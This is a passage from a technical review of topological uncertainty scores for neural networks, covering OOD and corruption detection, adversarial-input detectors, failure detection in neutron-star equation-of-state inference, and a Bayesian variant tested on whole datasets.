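Neural persistence, the earlier measure computed from trained weights alone, can be predicted closely from the variance of those weights in most networks. Girrbach and colleagues trained networks with two to four layers of weights on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten letters and digits. They varied the depth, width and activation function, which gave 72 combinations with 20 networks each. Within each combination, the logarithm of the variance of the scaled weights explained between 93.3% and 99.9% of the variation in neural persistence, and more than 96% in all but one. For classifiers with a single layer of weights, it explained about 99%.

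They also shuffled the weights within each layer, which preserves the variance but destroys any pattern in how large weights are distributed across units. In single-layer classifiers, shuffling changed neural persistence substantially. In deep networks, it mattered mainly in the first layer. In later layers, the change was mostly below 0.02, about as much as the value varies between training runs. None of their 144 statistical tests on later layers found a significant difference. With only 20 networks per test, this is weak evidence, but the small size of the changes also suggests that shuffling has little effect in those layers.

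Variance can also replace neural persistence in practice. When variance was used instead of neural persistence to decide when to stop training, training ended 1.3 to 2.3 epochs later on average, and test accuracy differed by less than 0.02 percentage points. Variance also distinguished MNIST networks trained with dropout or batch normalization from ordinary ones, as neural persistence had done for Rieck and colleagues. Neither measure could do this on Fashion-MNIST.

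This explanation does not apply directly to TU, because the variance of a network's weights is the same for every input and so can't account for differences between inputs. The closest equivalent is the variance of the edge weights in an activation graph, but the arrangement of those weights clearly affects the diagram. In the final layer with 312 inactive units, about 61% of the edges have zero weight, and they all belong to those units. Shuffling the edge weights would scatter the zeros and leave only about four of the 512 units with no positive edge, so the diagram would have about four zeros instead of 312.

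The arrangement matters because all the edges of a unit share its activation, not because the connections form an intricate pattern. The shuffling results suggest that the later layers of trained networks largely lack patterns that would affect a spanning tree. If so, the constants that multiply the activations differ between units mostly by chance, and the diagram adds little to a sorted list of activations.

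### Testing whether the spanning tree adds anything

The simplest control would replace each layer's diagram with one number, either the Euclidean length of its activations or the count of its active units. A stricter control would keep the sorted list of activations, each multiplied by its unit's largest connection weight, and drop the diagram's other entries. Each control would score an input as TU does, by its distance from the average for the predicted class. If the sorted list detected unfamiliar inputs as well as TU does, the spanning tree would be unnecessary.

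Lacombe and colleagues ran none of these controls, and neither did the follow-up studies described here. Girrbach and colleagues came closest in an experiment that removed much of the information about size. For each layer of an activation graph, they subtracted the mean edge weight and divided by the standard deviation before computing the diagram.

They tested whether each method could detect corruption in a batch of images, rather than in a single image. They computed each image's distance from the average diagram of every class, not just the predicted one, which they found more effective. They then compared each class's distances with those of clean images using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples come from the same distribution. They counted a batch as corrupted if any of the ten tests showed a significant difference, using a stricter threshold to account for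 the number of tests.

The table gives the percentage of corrupted MNIST batches that each method detected, with 100 images per batch. Pixel dropout turns random pixels black. The last column is for deep graph persistence, the paper's own method.

| Corruption | TU | TU, standardized | Deep graph persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 12.4 | 18.5 | 20.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 37.2 | 75.1 | 79.2 |
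| Uniform noise | 21.3 | 57.8 | 64.7 |
| Pixel dropout | 62.3 | 58.3 | 58.1 |

Standardization doubled the detection rate for Gaussian noise and nearly tripled it for uniform noise. TU's signal therefore can't consist only of activation size, and differences in size seem to have hidden much of the effect of noise. The unstandardized score did slightly better only on pixel dropout, probably because black pixels have a value of zero and reduce the activations, which a score sensitive to size can detect. The experiment doesn't isolate the spanning tree's contribution, though, because a sorted list of activations might have improved just as much if standardized.

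Deep graph persistence standardizes the edge weights and links the layers by drawing an edge from each input unit of the network to each output unit. To weight each new edge, the method finds the weakest edge on every path between the two units and takes the largest of these values. If one path has edges of weight 6 and 7 and the only other path has edges of weight 3 and 5, the new edge weighs 6. The diagram is the list of edge weights in the maximum spanning tree of this new graph. Most of the improvement over TU came from standardization, and linking the layers added a few points at most.

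Girrbach and colleagues also compared TU with MAGDiff and with a test on the full list of softmax probabilities, using fully connected networks. Averaging their detection rates over the four corruptions, again with 100 images per batch, gives these percentages:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probabilities | 18.2 | 29.3 | 46.7 |
| TU | 27.2 | 18.8 | 33.3 |
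| MAGDiff | 30.0 | 25.6 | 42.9 |
| Deep graph persistence | 42.3 | 33.4 | 55.6 |

TU did worse than MAGDiff on all three datasets, even though MAGDiff used only the final layer. This suggests that knowing which units are active is useful. TU also did worse than the softmax probabilities on two of the three datasets. Deep graph persistence's lead depends partly on the choice of corruptions. Girrbach and colleagues left rotated and zoomed images out of the comparison, and found the method less effective than the others on those images.

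Arnal and colleagues tried the most direct substitution, replacing the edge-by-edge distance in MAGDiff with TU and with variants of it. Their early analysis suggested no gain in performance despite the extra complexity. They published no figures for this, so the evidence is limited, but four of them had also worked on the original TU paper and had no obvious reason to understate its value.

Their other results support looking inside the network, even without topology. Across all their datasets and types of shift, MAGDiff detected an average of 40.7% of shifted batches of 100 images, compared with 24.7% for the softmax probabilities. On Fashion-MNIST, it detected 44.9% using the last layer and 53.7% using the third-to-last, compared with 46.2% for the softmax probabilities.

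### Under-optimized edges and adversarial inputs

*An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks* (2022) includes more explicit controls, although for a different task and a different kind of diagram. Its hypothesis is that ordinary inputs mostly use connections that training has strengthened, while adversarial inputs spread their activity over connections that training has barely improved, which the researchers call under-optimized edges.

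To find them, they measured how much each weight grew in absolute value during training:

$$|W_{\text{trained}}(i,j)|-|W_{\text{initial}}(i,j)|$$

In each layer they kept only the edges with the smallest growth, ranging from 2.5% of edges for a small MNIST network to 30% for a larger CIFAR-10 network. Which edges are kept depends on the network but not on the input, so every input's graph has the same edges. Gebhart and Schrater had instead kept each input's heaviest edges, which differ between inputs.

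The researchers combined the selected edges into a single graph, weighted them by activation in the usual way and computed a persistence diagram. They kept both coordinates of each point, as Gebhart and colleagues had done in 2019. They then trained a one-class support vector machine on diagrams of clean inputs. This type of model learns the boundary of a single group of examples, so the detector needed no examples of attacks.

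One test used a network trained on SVHN house numbers and an attack called projected gradient descent, which changes the pixels in many small steps that increase the network's error. The diagram-based detector reached an AUROC of 87.3%. Local intrinsic dimension, which examines how an input's neighbours are spread around it, reached 77.6%, and Mahalanobis distance, which measures the distance from class averages while allowing for correlations between units, reached 71.2%. When the researchers also trained the detectors on adversarial examples, the figures rose to 88.4%, 83.5% and 77.2%. The diagram-based detector gained least, which suggests that it depends less on advance knowledge of the attack.

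The diagrams also did best against two other attacks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, and were about level with the comparison methods on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the diagrams did better against projected gradient descent, but neither they nor local intrinsic dimension did much better than guessing against the other two attacks.

One control skipped the topology and gave the detector the weights of the selected edges as a plain list. This was competitive with the comparison methods on the small networks but much less effective than the diagrams on the larger ones. Another control, which used only the number of points in each diagram, matched the full diagrams in the two easiest settings but not on CIFAR-10. On larger networks, the diagrams therefore provided useful information that neither control did.

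The comparison with the plain list favours the diagrams in two ways. The researchers chose the fraction of edges that worked best for the diagrams and used the same fraction for the list. The list is also very long and keeps every edge in a fixed position, which makes it hard to learn from a limited number of clean examples. Sorting the list would have been a fairer test, because a diagram is also a short summary that ignores position. The results support using diagrams to detect adversarial inputs, but they don't show that TU's spanning trees, built from all the edges of one layer, are better than sorted activations.

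### Convolutional layers and skip connections

Lacombe and colleagues state that their method covers convolutional layers, which is mathematically true because a convolutional layer is equivalent to a fully connected one in which most weights are zero. *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks* gives an example with a 2-by-2 filter and a 3-by-3 image. The filter fits in four positions, so the full table of weights has 4 × 9 = 36 cells. Only 16 of them are nonzero, and each of the four filter weights appears in four of those.

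An output unit in a convolutional layer connects only to its own patch of the image. If every pixel in that patch is black, all the unit's edges have weight zero and it adds a zero to the diagram, so the number of zeros no longer equals the number of inactive input units. The diagram also depends less on the connections, because the layer reuses the same filter weights across the image. When the filter moves one pixel at a time, every pixel away from the border of a greyscale image is multiplied by each filter weight once. Its heaviest edge is therefore its brightness times the largest filter weight, which is the same for all these pixels. The diagram thus contains a sorted list of their brightnesses, scaled by that weight, whatever the image depicts.

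Researchers have mostly avoided applying the method to whole convolutional networks. Lacombe and colleagues, who tested on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, used only fully connected layers, and so did Arnal and colleagues. The study of under-optimized edges included every layer of its small networks but only the last convolutional and fully connected layers of the larger ones trained on SVHN and CIFAR-10. Ballester and colleagues describe a graph method by Watanabe and Yamana that includes convolution and pooling (which merges neighbouring activations), but it measures how much a network has overfitted and does not score individual inputs.

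Skip connections, which add the activations from one layer to those of a layer further on, are a different problem. Many modern networks use them, including the widely used ResNet family. In *Topology of Out-of-Distribution Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, Datta, Hennig and colleagues (2025) point out that a graph of two adjacent layers has no edge for such a connection, and conclude that the usual graph approach can't be used for networks that contain them.

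That conclusion is too strong for TU. The activations entering a layer already include whatever arrived through a skip connection, so one can still build the layer's graph and compare its diagram with a reference. For instance, Arnal and colleagues applied MAGDiff without difficulty to the ordinary fully connected layer at the end of ResNet18. But the graphs don't record how much of an activation came through a skip connection. If an activation of 5 is the sum of 4 from a skip connection and 1 from the layer before, the diagram is the same as if all 5 had come from the layer before. One could add an edge of weight 1 for each skip connection, but the graph would then span more than two layers and no longer be bipartite.

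Datta and colleagues analyzed activations in the next-to-last layer of ResNet18 instead of graphs of connections. They trained one network on MNIST and another on CIFAR-10, and used EMNIST and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data. They treated each image's activations as a point in a high-dimensional space, joined points at increasing distances, and recorded how long separate pieces and loops lasted. On average, these features lasted longer for unfamiliar images than for training or test images. This approach works with any architecture, but it describes a set of images and doesn't score individual ones.

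The formula $|W(i,j)\cdot x(i)|$ doesn't directly apply to the attention step in transformers, the networks behind current language models, because that step multiplies activations by other activations instead of by fixed weights. Ballester and colleagues noted in 2023 that most topological studies of neural networks had used older fully connected and convolutional designs and revealed nothing about transformers. They also called for more experiments that remove one component at a time, citing the finding that simpler statistics captured most of what neural persistence measures.

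## August 2025: detecting failed predictions, and the effect of network size

The 2021 experiments did not show whether TU can pick out individual wrong predictions among inputs of a familiar kind. Fukushima and Kamata tested this on a nuclear physics problem in *Topological Uncertainty for Anomaly Detection in the Neural-network EoS Inference* (2025). They say lectures by Yuichi Ike, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, inspired the work. Their network estimates quantities instead of choosing a class, so they had to change how TU groups its training inputs.

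### Inferring pressure from masses and radii

A neutron star typically has a mass of one to two solar masses and a radius of 10 to 14 km, as Fukushima (2026) explains in his lectures *What can we learn about QCD and related physics from astrophysical observations?* A cubic centimetre of the star has an average mass of about 380 million tonnes. Physicists want to know the equation of state of this matter, which gives its pressure at each energy density.

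To calculate a star from an equation of state, one chooses a pressure at the centre and follows it outwards until it reaches zero at the surface. This uses the Tolman–Oppenheimer–Volkoff equations, which balance pressure against gravity in general relativity, and gives the star's mass and radius. Repeating the calculation for other central pressures gives a curve of mass against radius.

Astronomers can measure some stars' masses and radii but not the equation of state, so Fukushima and Kamata trained networks to infer the equation of state from masses and radii. The 40 inputs are the masses and radii of 20 simulated stars. The five outputs are the squared speeds of sound in five successive ranges of energy density. The squared speed of sound is the rate at which pressure rises with energy density, so adding up the rises gives the pressure at the end of each range. Fukushima and Kamata drew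 20 samples from each of 20,000 simulated mass–radius curves, which gave 400,000 cases, and kept a tenth of these for validation.

Such a network returns five numbers with no indication of how reliable they are. A year later, in *Quantifying uncertainty in the neutron-star equation of state*, da Silva and Farias (2026) estimated the uncertainty of a similar network by feeding it many slightly different versions of the observed data. At high densities, the resulting range was much narrower than those from two methods that estimate full probability distributions.

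They attribute this to the training objective. Suppose two equations of state fit the same stars equally well, but the squared speed of sound at high density, as a fraction of the squared speed of light, is 0.2 in one and 0.8 in the other. A network trained to minimize squared error returns 0.5, which is wrong in both cases. Slightly different inputs still give about 0.5, so the answers vary little even though the true value is very uncertain. Fukushima and Kamata used a loss based on logarithms, which gives a somewhat different average but has the same weakness.

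TU cannot distinguish between two cases with identical inputs, even if the network's answer is acceptable for one and far off for the other, because the activations depend only on the input. This limit applies to any score computed from a single run of the network.

### One reference for successes and one for failures

To label each case, Fukushima and Kamata compare the inferred pressures $\hat p_n$ with the true pressures $p_n$ in the three lowest ranges and take the largest difference between their logarithms:

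$$\Delta=\max_{n\le 3}\,\bigl|\log p_n-\log\hat p_n\bigr|$$

The case is a success if $\Delta$ is below a chosen tolerance and a failure otherwise. The tolerances ranged from 0.1 to 0.8. With natural logarithms, a tolerance of 0.1 allows an error of about 10%, and 0.8 allows the pressure to be wrong by a factor of 2.2. If the true pressures are 10, 40 and 120 and the network infers 11, 35 and 130, the three differences are 0.10, 0.13 and 0.08. $\Delta$ is the largest of these, 0.13, so the case is a failure at a tolerance of 0.1 and a success at 0.2.

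The test ignores errors in the two highest density ranges, and many of the predictions it counts as successes have large errors there. This makes the test less useful, because da Silva and Farias found the misleadingly narrow uncertainty at the highest densities.

The rest of the method has four steps:

1. Run the training cases through the trained network and label each one a success or a failure.
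2. Compute the persistence diagrams of every layer and average them separately for the two labels. Each layer then has two reference diagrams.
3. For a new input, compute TU twice, once against the success references ($\mathrm{TU}_0$) and once against the failure references ($\mathrm{TU}_1$).
4. Give the input the label with the smaller TU.

An input with a $\mathrm{TU}_0$ of 0.50 and a $\mathrm{TU}_1$ of 0.45 counts as a suspected failure. The method needs no threshold. The two labels replace the predicted classes used in the original score.

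Unlike the 2021 score, Fukushima and Kamata's version needs known failures, so it requires the true answer for every training case and enough wrong predictions to average. A simulation can provide both. The method is harder to apply to image classifiers, because they often make very few mistakes on their training data. A network that classifies 99.9% of 60,000 training images correctly leaves only 60 failures, spread over all its classes. Failures on separate labelled images could be used instead, but those images also take effort to label.

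This version also differs from the original score, in which a large TU means that an input is unlike the training data, because it only compares $\mathrm{TU}_0$ with $\mathrm{TU}_1$. If an input has a $\mathrm{TU}_0$ of 5.0 and a $\mathrm{TU}_1$ of 5.1, the method labels it a success, although it may resemble neither group. Detecting OOD inputs as well would require keeping a threshold on the smaller of the two values.

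### Cross-TU and the two success rates

Fukushima and Kamata tested the method on new cases, 500 successes and 500 failures for each setting. They call the average TU of one group against one kind of reference the cross-TU. For the set $\mathcal X_k$ of test inputs with true label $k$, measured against the references of label $j$, it is

$$\mathrm{TU}_j(\mathcal X_k)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal X_k|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal X_k}\mathrm{TU}_j(x)$$

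Predictions and references are each labeled 0 for success or 1 for failure, which gives four combinations. The method should work when failures have a smaller cross-TU against the failure references than against the success references, and the reverse holds for successes.

An average can hide what happens to individual inputs. Suppose three failures have $\mathrm{TU}_1$ values of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9 and $\mathrm{TU}_0$ values of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The method labels the first two correctly, but the cross-TU is 0.43 against the failure references and 0.33 against the success references. A reader who saw only these averages could wrongly conclude that the method does badly on failures.

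The main results are two success rates. $R_0$ is the share of true successes that the method labels as successes, and $R_1$ is the share of true failures that it labels as failures. A low $R_0$ means many false alarms, and a low $R_1$ means many missed failures. The overall rate across all test cases is the average of $R_0$ and $R_1$, because the two groups are the same size. Random guessing would give an overall rate of 50%.

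### Detection rates and the odd network

Fukushima and Kamata trained networks with nine designs and published detection rates for four of them. The table lists the designs in order of size. The weight counts are calculated from the layer sizes and exclude biases. For example, a network with two hidden layers of 80 units has 40 × 80 + 80 × 80 + 80 × 5 = 10,000 weights.

| Units in hidden layers | Connection weights | Validation loss | Detection rates published |
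|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3,600 | 0.0189 | no |
| 160 | 7,200 | 0.0175 | no |
| 80–80 | 10,000 | 0.0155 | yes |
| 80–80–80 | 16,400 | 0.0143 | no |
| 80–80–80–80 | 22,800 | 0.0136 | yes |
| 160–160 | 32,800 | 0.0146 | yes |
| 160–160–80 | 45,200 | 0.0138 | no |
| 160–160–80–80 | 51,600 | 0.0135 | yes |
| 160–160–160–160 | 84,000 | 0.0135 | no |

The best success rate was above 90%. At the strictest tolerance (0.1), $R_0$ was only about 60% to 80%, and it improved little once the tolerance reached 0.2 to 0.3. $R_1$ rose steeply over the same range and neared 100% for three of the four networks. A strict tolerance probably makes the task harder because many cases lie near the border between success and failure. At a tolerance of 0.1, a largest error of 0.099 counts as a success and one of 0.101 as a failure, though the two cases may be nearly identical inside the network.

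The overall rate was generally higher for larger networks, and the largest, 160–160–80–80, did best overall. The smallest of the four, with two layers of 80 units, recognized most failures but had a low $R_0$ at every tolerance.

The network with four layers of 80 units did not fit this pattern. Its $R_0$ was slightly better than that of the largest network, but much worse than all the others at recognizing failures. Fukushima and Kamata found this puzzling, partly because they describe the network as the second largest of the four. By number of weights it is the third largest, with 22,800 against 32,800 for the 160–160 network. The result is still puzzling with the order corrected, because the network is worse at recognizing failures than the 80–80 network, which has fewer than half as many weights.

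Depth alone can't explain the result, since the best network also has four hidden layers. Narrow layers alone can't explain it either, since the 80–80 network recognizes failures well. The odd network also does its main task about as well as the best network, with a validation loss of 0.0136 compared with 0.0135, and better than the 160–160 network.

One possible explanation is that there are two opposite kinds of failure. Fukushima and Kamata observed that when a network overestimates the pressure in the lowest range, it tends to underestimate it in the next, and vice versa. If the two kinds shift the diagrams in opposite directions, their average may be close to the success reference. For example, if the success reference for a layer is {6, 4, 3}, and half the failures have the diagram {9, 4, 3} and the other half have {5, 4, 3}, the failure reference is {7, 4, 3}. A failure with the diagram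 {5, 4, 3} is 0.58 from the success reference and 1.15 from the failure reference, so the method labels it a success. It would miss half the failures while labelling every typical success correctly, which resembles the odd network's results.

The published histograms are consistent with this. For the odd network, the failures' TU values are widely spread, and the values measured against the two references overlap. But a single, very varied group would produce much the same histograms, so they don't show that there are two groups. Averaging overestimates and underestimates separately would give three references per layer and test the idea directly.

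The result could also be due to chance in training. A second network of the same design, started from different random weights, might behave normally, and the published figures don't include the spread over repeated runs. Sampling error in the test cases is too small to explain a large gap, because a rate of 90% measured on 500 cases has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points.

### How strong is the evidence for a size effect?

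The evidence that larger networks help TU is fairly weak because it comes from four designs, one of which is an exception. The cleanest comparison is between 80–80 and 160–160, which differ only in width. Doubling the depth of 80–80 to four layers of 80 improved $R_0$ but greatly reduced $R_1$. The 160–160–160–160 network would have been a natural test of the trend, but its detection rates are missing. *Uncertainty of Network Topology with Applications to Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yeh and Yang, 2025) describes a later experiment on the effect of depth in Bayesian networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights.

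The networks are also tested on different inputs, because each network's own predictions determine which inputs count as successes and which as failures. A more accurate network gets some of the easier inputs right, so its 500 failures differ from those of a less accurate network. Comparing the networks on inputs that all of them got wrong, and on inputs that all of them got right, would show the effect of size more clearly.

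Fukushima and Kamata conclude that the method is robust to moderate changes in its settings. This is hard to reconcile with their result for the network with four layers of 80 units, and they write in their abstract that performance depends on the network's design. A user who chose that network for its low validation loss would have ended up with a poor failure detector, but could have noticed this before using it by testing it on known failures.

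### Where the two references differ

For all four networks, the success and failure references differ mainly in roughly the ten largest entries. The diagram for a layer with 80 units on each side has 159 entries, so most of them carry little information about whether the prediction failed.

If the distance is the root mean square, as in the original score, the uninformative entries don't affect which reference is nearer within a single layer. Where the two references have the same value, an entry adds the same amount to both squared distances. But these entries reduce the layer's influence on the average over layers. Suppose the informative entries alone give total squared differences of 9 and 4, or distances of 3 and 2 before dividing by the length of the list. If the other entries add 100 to both totals, the distances become 10.4 and 10.2. The gap shrinks from 1 to about 0.2, so another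 layer with a smaller real signal can affect the average more than this one.

Comparing only the ten or twenty largest entries would therefore be worth trying. A sorted list of rescaled activations might work just as well, but Fukushima and Kamata did not run that control either.

### How many alarms would be real

For the smallest network, $R_0$ is low because TU tends to mistake correct inferences for incorrect ones, which produces false alarms. Fukushima and Kamata write instead that TU tends to mistake incorrect inferences for correct ones and that this lowers $R_0$. But $R_0$ is calculated only from correct inferences, so such mistakes can't affect it.

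False alarms matter more in practice than the test suggests, because half the test cases are failures, whereas more than 80% of the networks' predictions were successes at tolerances above 0.2. Fukushima and Kamata put the share of failures at 10% to 20%.

Assume that 15% of cases fail, and that the method labels 95% of failures and 80% of successes correctly. These rates are illustrative, but they are similar to the published ones. Among 2,000 cases there are 300 failures and 1,700 successes:

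| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 300 failures | 285 | 15 |
| 1,700 successes | 340 | 1,360 |

Only 285 of the 625 alarms, or about 46%, are correct. On a balanced test, this detector would label 87.5% of cases correctly. On the realistic mix, it labels 1,645 of 2,000 cases correctly, or about 82%, which is less than the 85% it would get by never raising an alarm.

The alarm could still be useful. Among the 1,375 cases without an alarm, only 15 are failures, so discarding the flagged cases cuts the failure rate from 15% to about 1%. It also discards 340 good predictions, a fifth of all the good ones. That may be acceptable in a simulation study with plenty of cases, but much less so for the real neutron stars, where there is only one set of observations to analyse. Even if the alarm flagged 92% of failures and left 92% of good predictions unflagged, a third of the alarms would be false.

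A user could reduce false alarms, but miss more failures, by adding a margin to the rule, for example by raising an alarm only if $\mathrm{TU}_1$ is at least 0.1 lower than $\mathrm{TU}_0$. The published rates describe only the rule with no margin, so they depend both on how well the scores separate the groups and on where the threshold is set. The low $R_0$ of the 80–80 network may be partly due to a badly placed threshold. An AUROC for the difference between the two TU values would have shown whether it is, and would also have allowed a fairer comparison between networks.

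Fukushima and Kamata say the method still needs quantitative guarantees of reliability. Conformal prediction is one way to get them. It uses cases with known answers to set a limit, and requires few assumptions about their distribution. *Conformal prediction for uncertainties in the neutron star equation of state* (Yousefi Dezdarani, Curry and colleagues, 2026) uses it to put intervals around pressures and radii, but does not use TU.

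The same idea would work for false alarms. One would compute $\mathrm{TU}_0-\mathrm{TU}_1$ for 500 successes that played no part in building the references, sort the values from lowest to highest, and use the 476th as the threshold (0.95 × 501, rounded up). A new success would then have at most a 5% chance of exceeding it. This guarantee doesn't cover how many failures the method catches. It also holds only on average over all successes, so the rate of false alarms could be higher for some groups. Yousefi Dezdarani and colleagues found that a simple conformal method covered too many cases at low densities and too few at high densities, and they needed a more adaptive version to correct this. The guarantee also requires the new cases to come from the same distribution as the 500, and real stars may not match the simulations.

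### Missing baselines

Fukushima and Kamata say that TU complements output-based uncertainty measures and responds to differences in the hidden layers even when the output is misleadingly confident. They did not compare TU with any output-based measure, so this claim remains untested. They could not have used softmax confidence, because the network has no classes, but other output-based measures were available.

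Fujimoto, Fukushima and colleagues had described two methods in their own earlier paper, *Uncertainty quantification in the machine-learning inference from neutron star probability distribution* (2024). The first trains several networks on random subsets of the data and treats disagreement between them as uncertainty. The second, which they introduced in that paper, draws many possible masses and radii from the probability distribution of the observations, runs each set through the network and measures the spread of the results. Either could have produced a score for each test case.

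TU might well have outperformed these methods. Fujimoto and colleagues themselves doubted whether disagreement between networks reliably grows as observations become less certain, and the narrow ranges that da Silva and Farias found came from the second kind of method. TU also needs only one trained network, whereas the first method needs several.

Because TU learns from known failures here, part of its success may come from the labels rather than the diagrams. A stricter baseline would use the same labels. The simplest would apply the nearest-average rule to the 40 inputs or the five outputs, after rescaling them to comparable sizes. If some equations of state are harder to infer than others, even the five outputs might show which predictions are likely to fail.

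An inferred equation of state can also be checked without known failures, by solving the Tolman–Oppenheimer–Volkoff equations with it and seeing whether the resulting curve passes through the 20 stars. If the curve misses them, the inference has failed. This check can't catch every failure, because different equations of state can produce nearly the same curve. When da Silva and Farias varied the equation of state at the highest densities in one of their two models, the masses and radii changed by less than the observational errors. TU would be most valuable for predictions that fit the stars but have the wrong pressures, so testing it on only those cases would be more informative than a higher success rate on all failures.

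## November 2025: a Bayesian version that tests whole datasets

Lacombe and colleagues' score and Fukushima and Kamata's version of it both compare an input's diagrams with stored reference diagrams from a single trained network. Yeh and Yang instead run each input through many slightly different networks and measure how much its diagrams vary across them, without using reference diagrams. They compare these values between whole datasets, so their results don't show how well the score works on a single input.

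### A distribution over weights

Ordinary training ends with one number for every weight. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over the weights instead. It starts from a prior, $p(\theta)$, which describes the plausible weights before any data arrive ($\theta$ stands for all the weights and biases). The likelihood, $p(\mathcal D\mid\theta)$, is the probability that a network with those weights gives to the training labels. Together they determine the posterior:

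$$\pi(\theta\mid\mathcal D)\;\propto\;p(\mathcal D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)$$

To make a prediction, one samples several networks from the posterior and averages their class probabilities.

The exact posterior is too hard to compute for most networks, so Yeh and Yang use Bayes-by-Backprop. This algorithm approximates the posterior with a separate normal distribution for each weight and learns each distribution's mean and standard deviation. A weight with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 might be 1.9 in one sampled network and 2.1 in the next.

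The training data limit which weights are plausible, so the sampled networks should respond similarly to familiar inputs. Ideally, their responses to unfamiliar inputs will differ.

### The variance of an input's diagrams

Predictive topological uncertainty (pTU) applies this idea to persistence diagrams. For an input $x$, the algorithm is:

1. Sample $m$ networks from the posterior. Yeh and Yang use 30.
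2. Feed $x$ to each network and compute the persistence diagram of every layer.
3. For each layer, average the $m$ diagrams position by position.
4. Compute the layer's variance, which is the average squared distance between the $m$ diagrams and their average.
5. Average the variances over the layers.

With the same distance between diagrams as in the 2021 score, this gives

$$\mathrm{pTU}(x)\approx\frac1L\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac1m\sum_{s=1}^{m}\mathrm{Dist}\bigl(D_\ell^{(s)}(x),\,\overline D_\ell(x)\bigr)^2$$

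where $D_\ell^{(s)}(x)$ is the diagram from sampled network $s$ and $\overline D_\ell(x)$ is the average over the sampled networks. The exact definition averages over the entire posterior.

Suppose three sampled networks give the diagrams {6, 4, 3}, {7, 4, 2} and {5, 4, 1} for one layer. Their average is {6, 4, 2}. The diagrams' squared differences from this average add up to 1, 1 and 2, respectively, so the squared distances are 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3, and the layer's variance is about 0.44. If the only other layer has a variance of 0.10, the input's pTU is about 0.27.

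Thirty networks give a rough estimate of how much an entry in the diagram varies between networks. If the entry is normally distributed, the standard error of its estimated variance is about 26% of the true variance. Averaging over many entries reduces this error, but by less if the entries are positively correlated.

The method also needs 30 times as many spanning trees. Yeh and Yang's main network has 784 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 16 units, and 10 outputs. Its first layer has 50,176 edges, an eighth as many as the layer Lacombe and colleagues timed. If the time is proportional to the number of edges, the first layer alone would take about 3.5 seconds per image with the same software.

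### Disagreement instead of distance

pTU doesn't use predicted classes, and it needs the training inputs only to find the posterior. It therefore doesn't jump when a small change to an input changes the predicted class, as the 2021 score can.

However, it no longer compares the input with the training data. A large pTU indicates an unfamiliar input only if the sampled networks disagree more on such inputs, which isn't guaranteed. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) gives a counterexample with two candidate functions that differ everywhere. Once data from a limited region have ruled out one of them, no uncertainty remains, even far from the data. The paper also studies infinitely wide networks, for which exact Bayesian inference is possible. With common designs, the predictions' uncertainty did not reflect where the training data lay.

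Networks can also have different diagrams while making identical predictions. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling all the weights into a hidden layer and halving all the weights out of it changes no prediction, but it doubles every value in the diagram for the connections into that layer, for example from {6, 4, 3} to {12, 8, 6}. pTU would count this as disagreement. Bayes-by-Backprop makes such large differences unlikely because it samples around a single set of weights, but the samples therefore cover only a small part of the networks that fit the data.

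Image brightness has a more direct effect. Doubling all the pixel values doubles the first layer's diagram in every sampled network, which quadruples its variance, from 0.44 to 1.78 in the example. An entirely black image has a first-layer variance of zero, however different it is from the training data. A difference in pTU between two datasets may therefore come mostly from one having brighter images.

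### The stability theorem

Yeh and Yang prove that similar datasets have similar distributions of pTU. For random inputs $X$ and $Y$ and any $p\ge 1$,

$$W_p\bigl(\mathrm{pTU}(X),\,\mathrm{pTU}(Y)\bigr)\le C\cdot W_p(X,Y)$$

Here $W_p$ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the values of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. For two equally long lists of numbers, it compares the sorted entries, as the distance between diagrams does. The theorem assumes that the inputs are bounded, the activation function never increases the difference between two totals (true of ReLU and the sigmoid), and the posterior is normal. The constant $C$ depends on the network's architecture, its weights and the range of the inputs.

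The main step of the proof bounds how much pTU can differ between two inputs. It builds on Lacombe and colleagues' bound on how far a diagram can move. Because a variance involves squares, and $a^2-b^2=(a-b)(a+b)$, the proof must also bound the size of the diagrams, which requires bounded inputs. Without them, no constant would be large enough, since the first layer's variance grows with the square of the brightness.

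Two steps in the proof need repair. One assumes that an input of zeros produces activations of zero. This is false for a ReLU unit with a positive bias and for a sigmoid unit without a bias, which outputs 0.5. Adding a constant to the upper bound on the activations fixes this. The other step treats the sizes of the weights as fixed, although they differ between sampled networks and a normal distribution puts no limit on them. Averaging over the posterior should solve that problem, because the averages are finite.

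Even with these repairs, the theorem doesn't show that pTU can detect unfamiliar data. Yeh and Yang conclude that stability allows pTU to distinguish OOD datasets, but the inequality, like the limit for the 2021 score, only prevents similar data from having very different scores, so it would hold even if every input had a score of 0.

### The permutation test

Yeh and Yang compare two datasets by computing the pTU of every image in both and measuring the Wasserstein distance between the two lists of values. They then pool the values, shuffle them, split them into two groups of the original sizes and measure the distance again. They repeat this many times, and the p-value is the share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the original. If it is below 0.05, they conclude that the datasets come from different distributions.

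Suppose one dataset has pTU values of 1, 2 and 3 and the other has 4, 5 and 6. Pairing the values in sorted order gives differences that add up to 9. Of the 20 ways to split six values into two groups of three, only the original split and the same split with the groups swapped reach 9, so the exact p-value is 2/20, or 0.1. With values of 1 to 4 and 5 to 8, the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.029. The datasets are completely separated in both cases, but only the larger ones give a significant result.

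If no shuffle reaches the original distance, the published formula gives a p-value of exactly 0. According to *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016), such estimates are usually too low by about one divided by the number of shuffles. If $b$ of $M$ shuffles reach the original distance, the corrected value is $(b+1)/(M+1)$. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that this value is exact for certain ways of drawing the shuffles. With 1,000 shuffles, the smallest possible corrected value is about 0.001.

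If each dataset is scored with a different sample of 30 networks, all the pTU values within a dataset share a sampling error, and the test could detect a difference between the networks rather than the images. Using the same 30 networks for both datasets avoids this.

### A small p-value says little about single inputs

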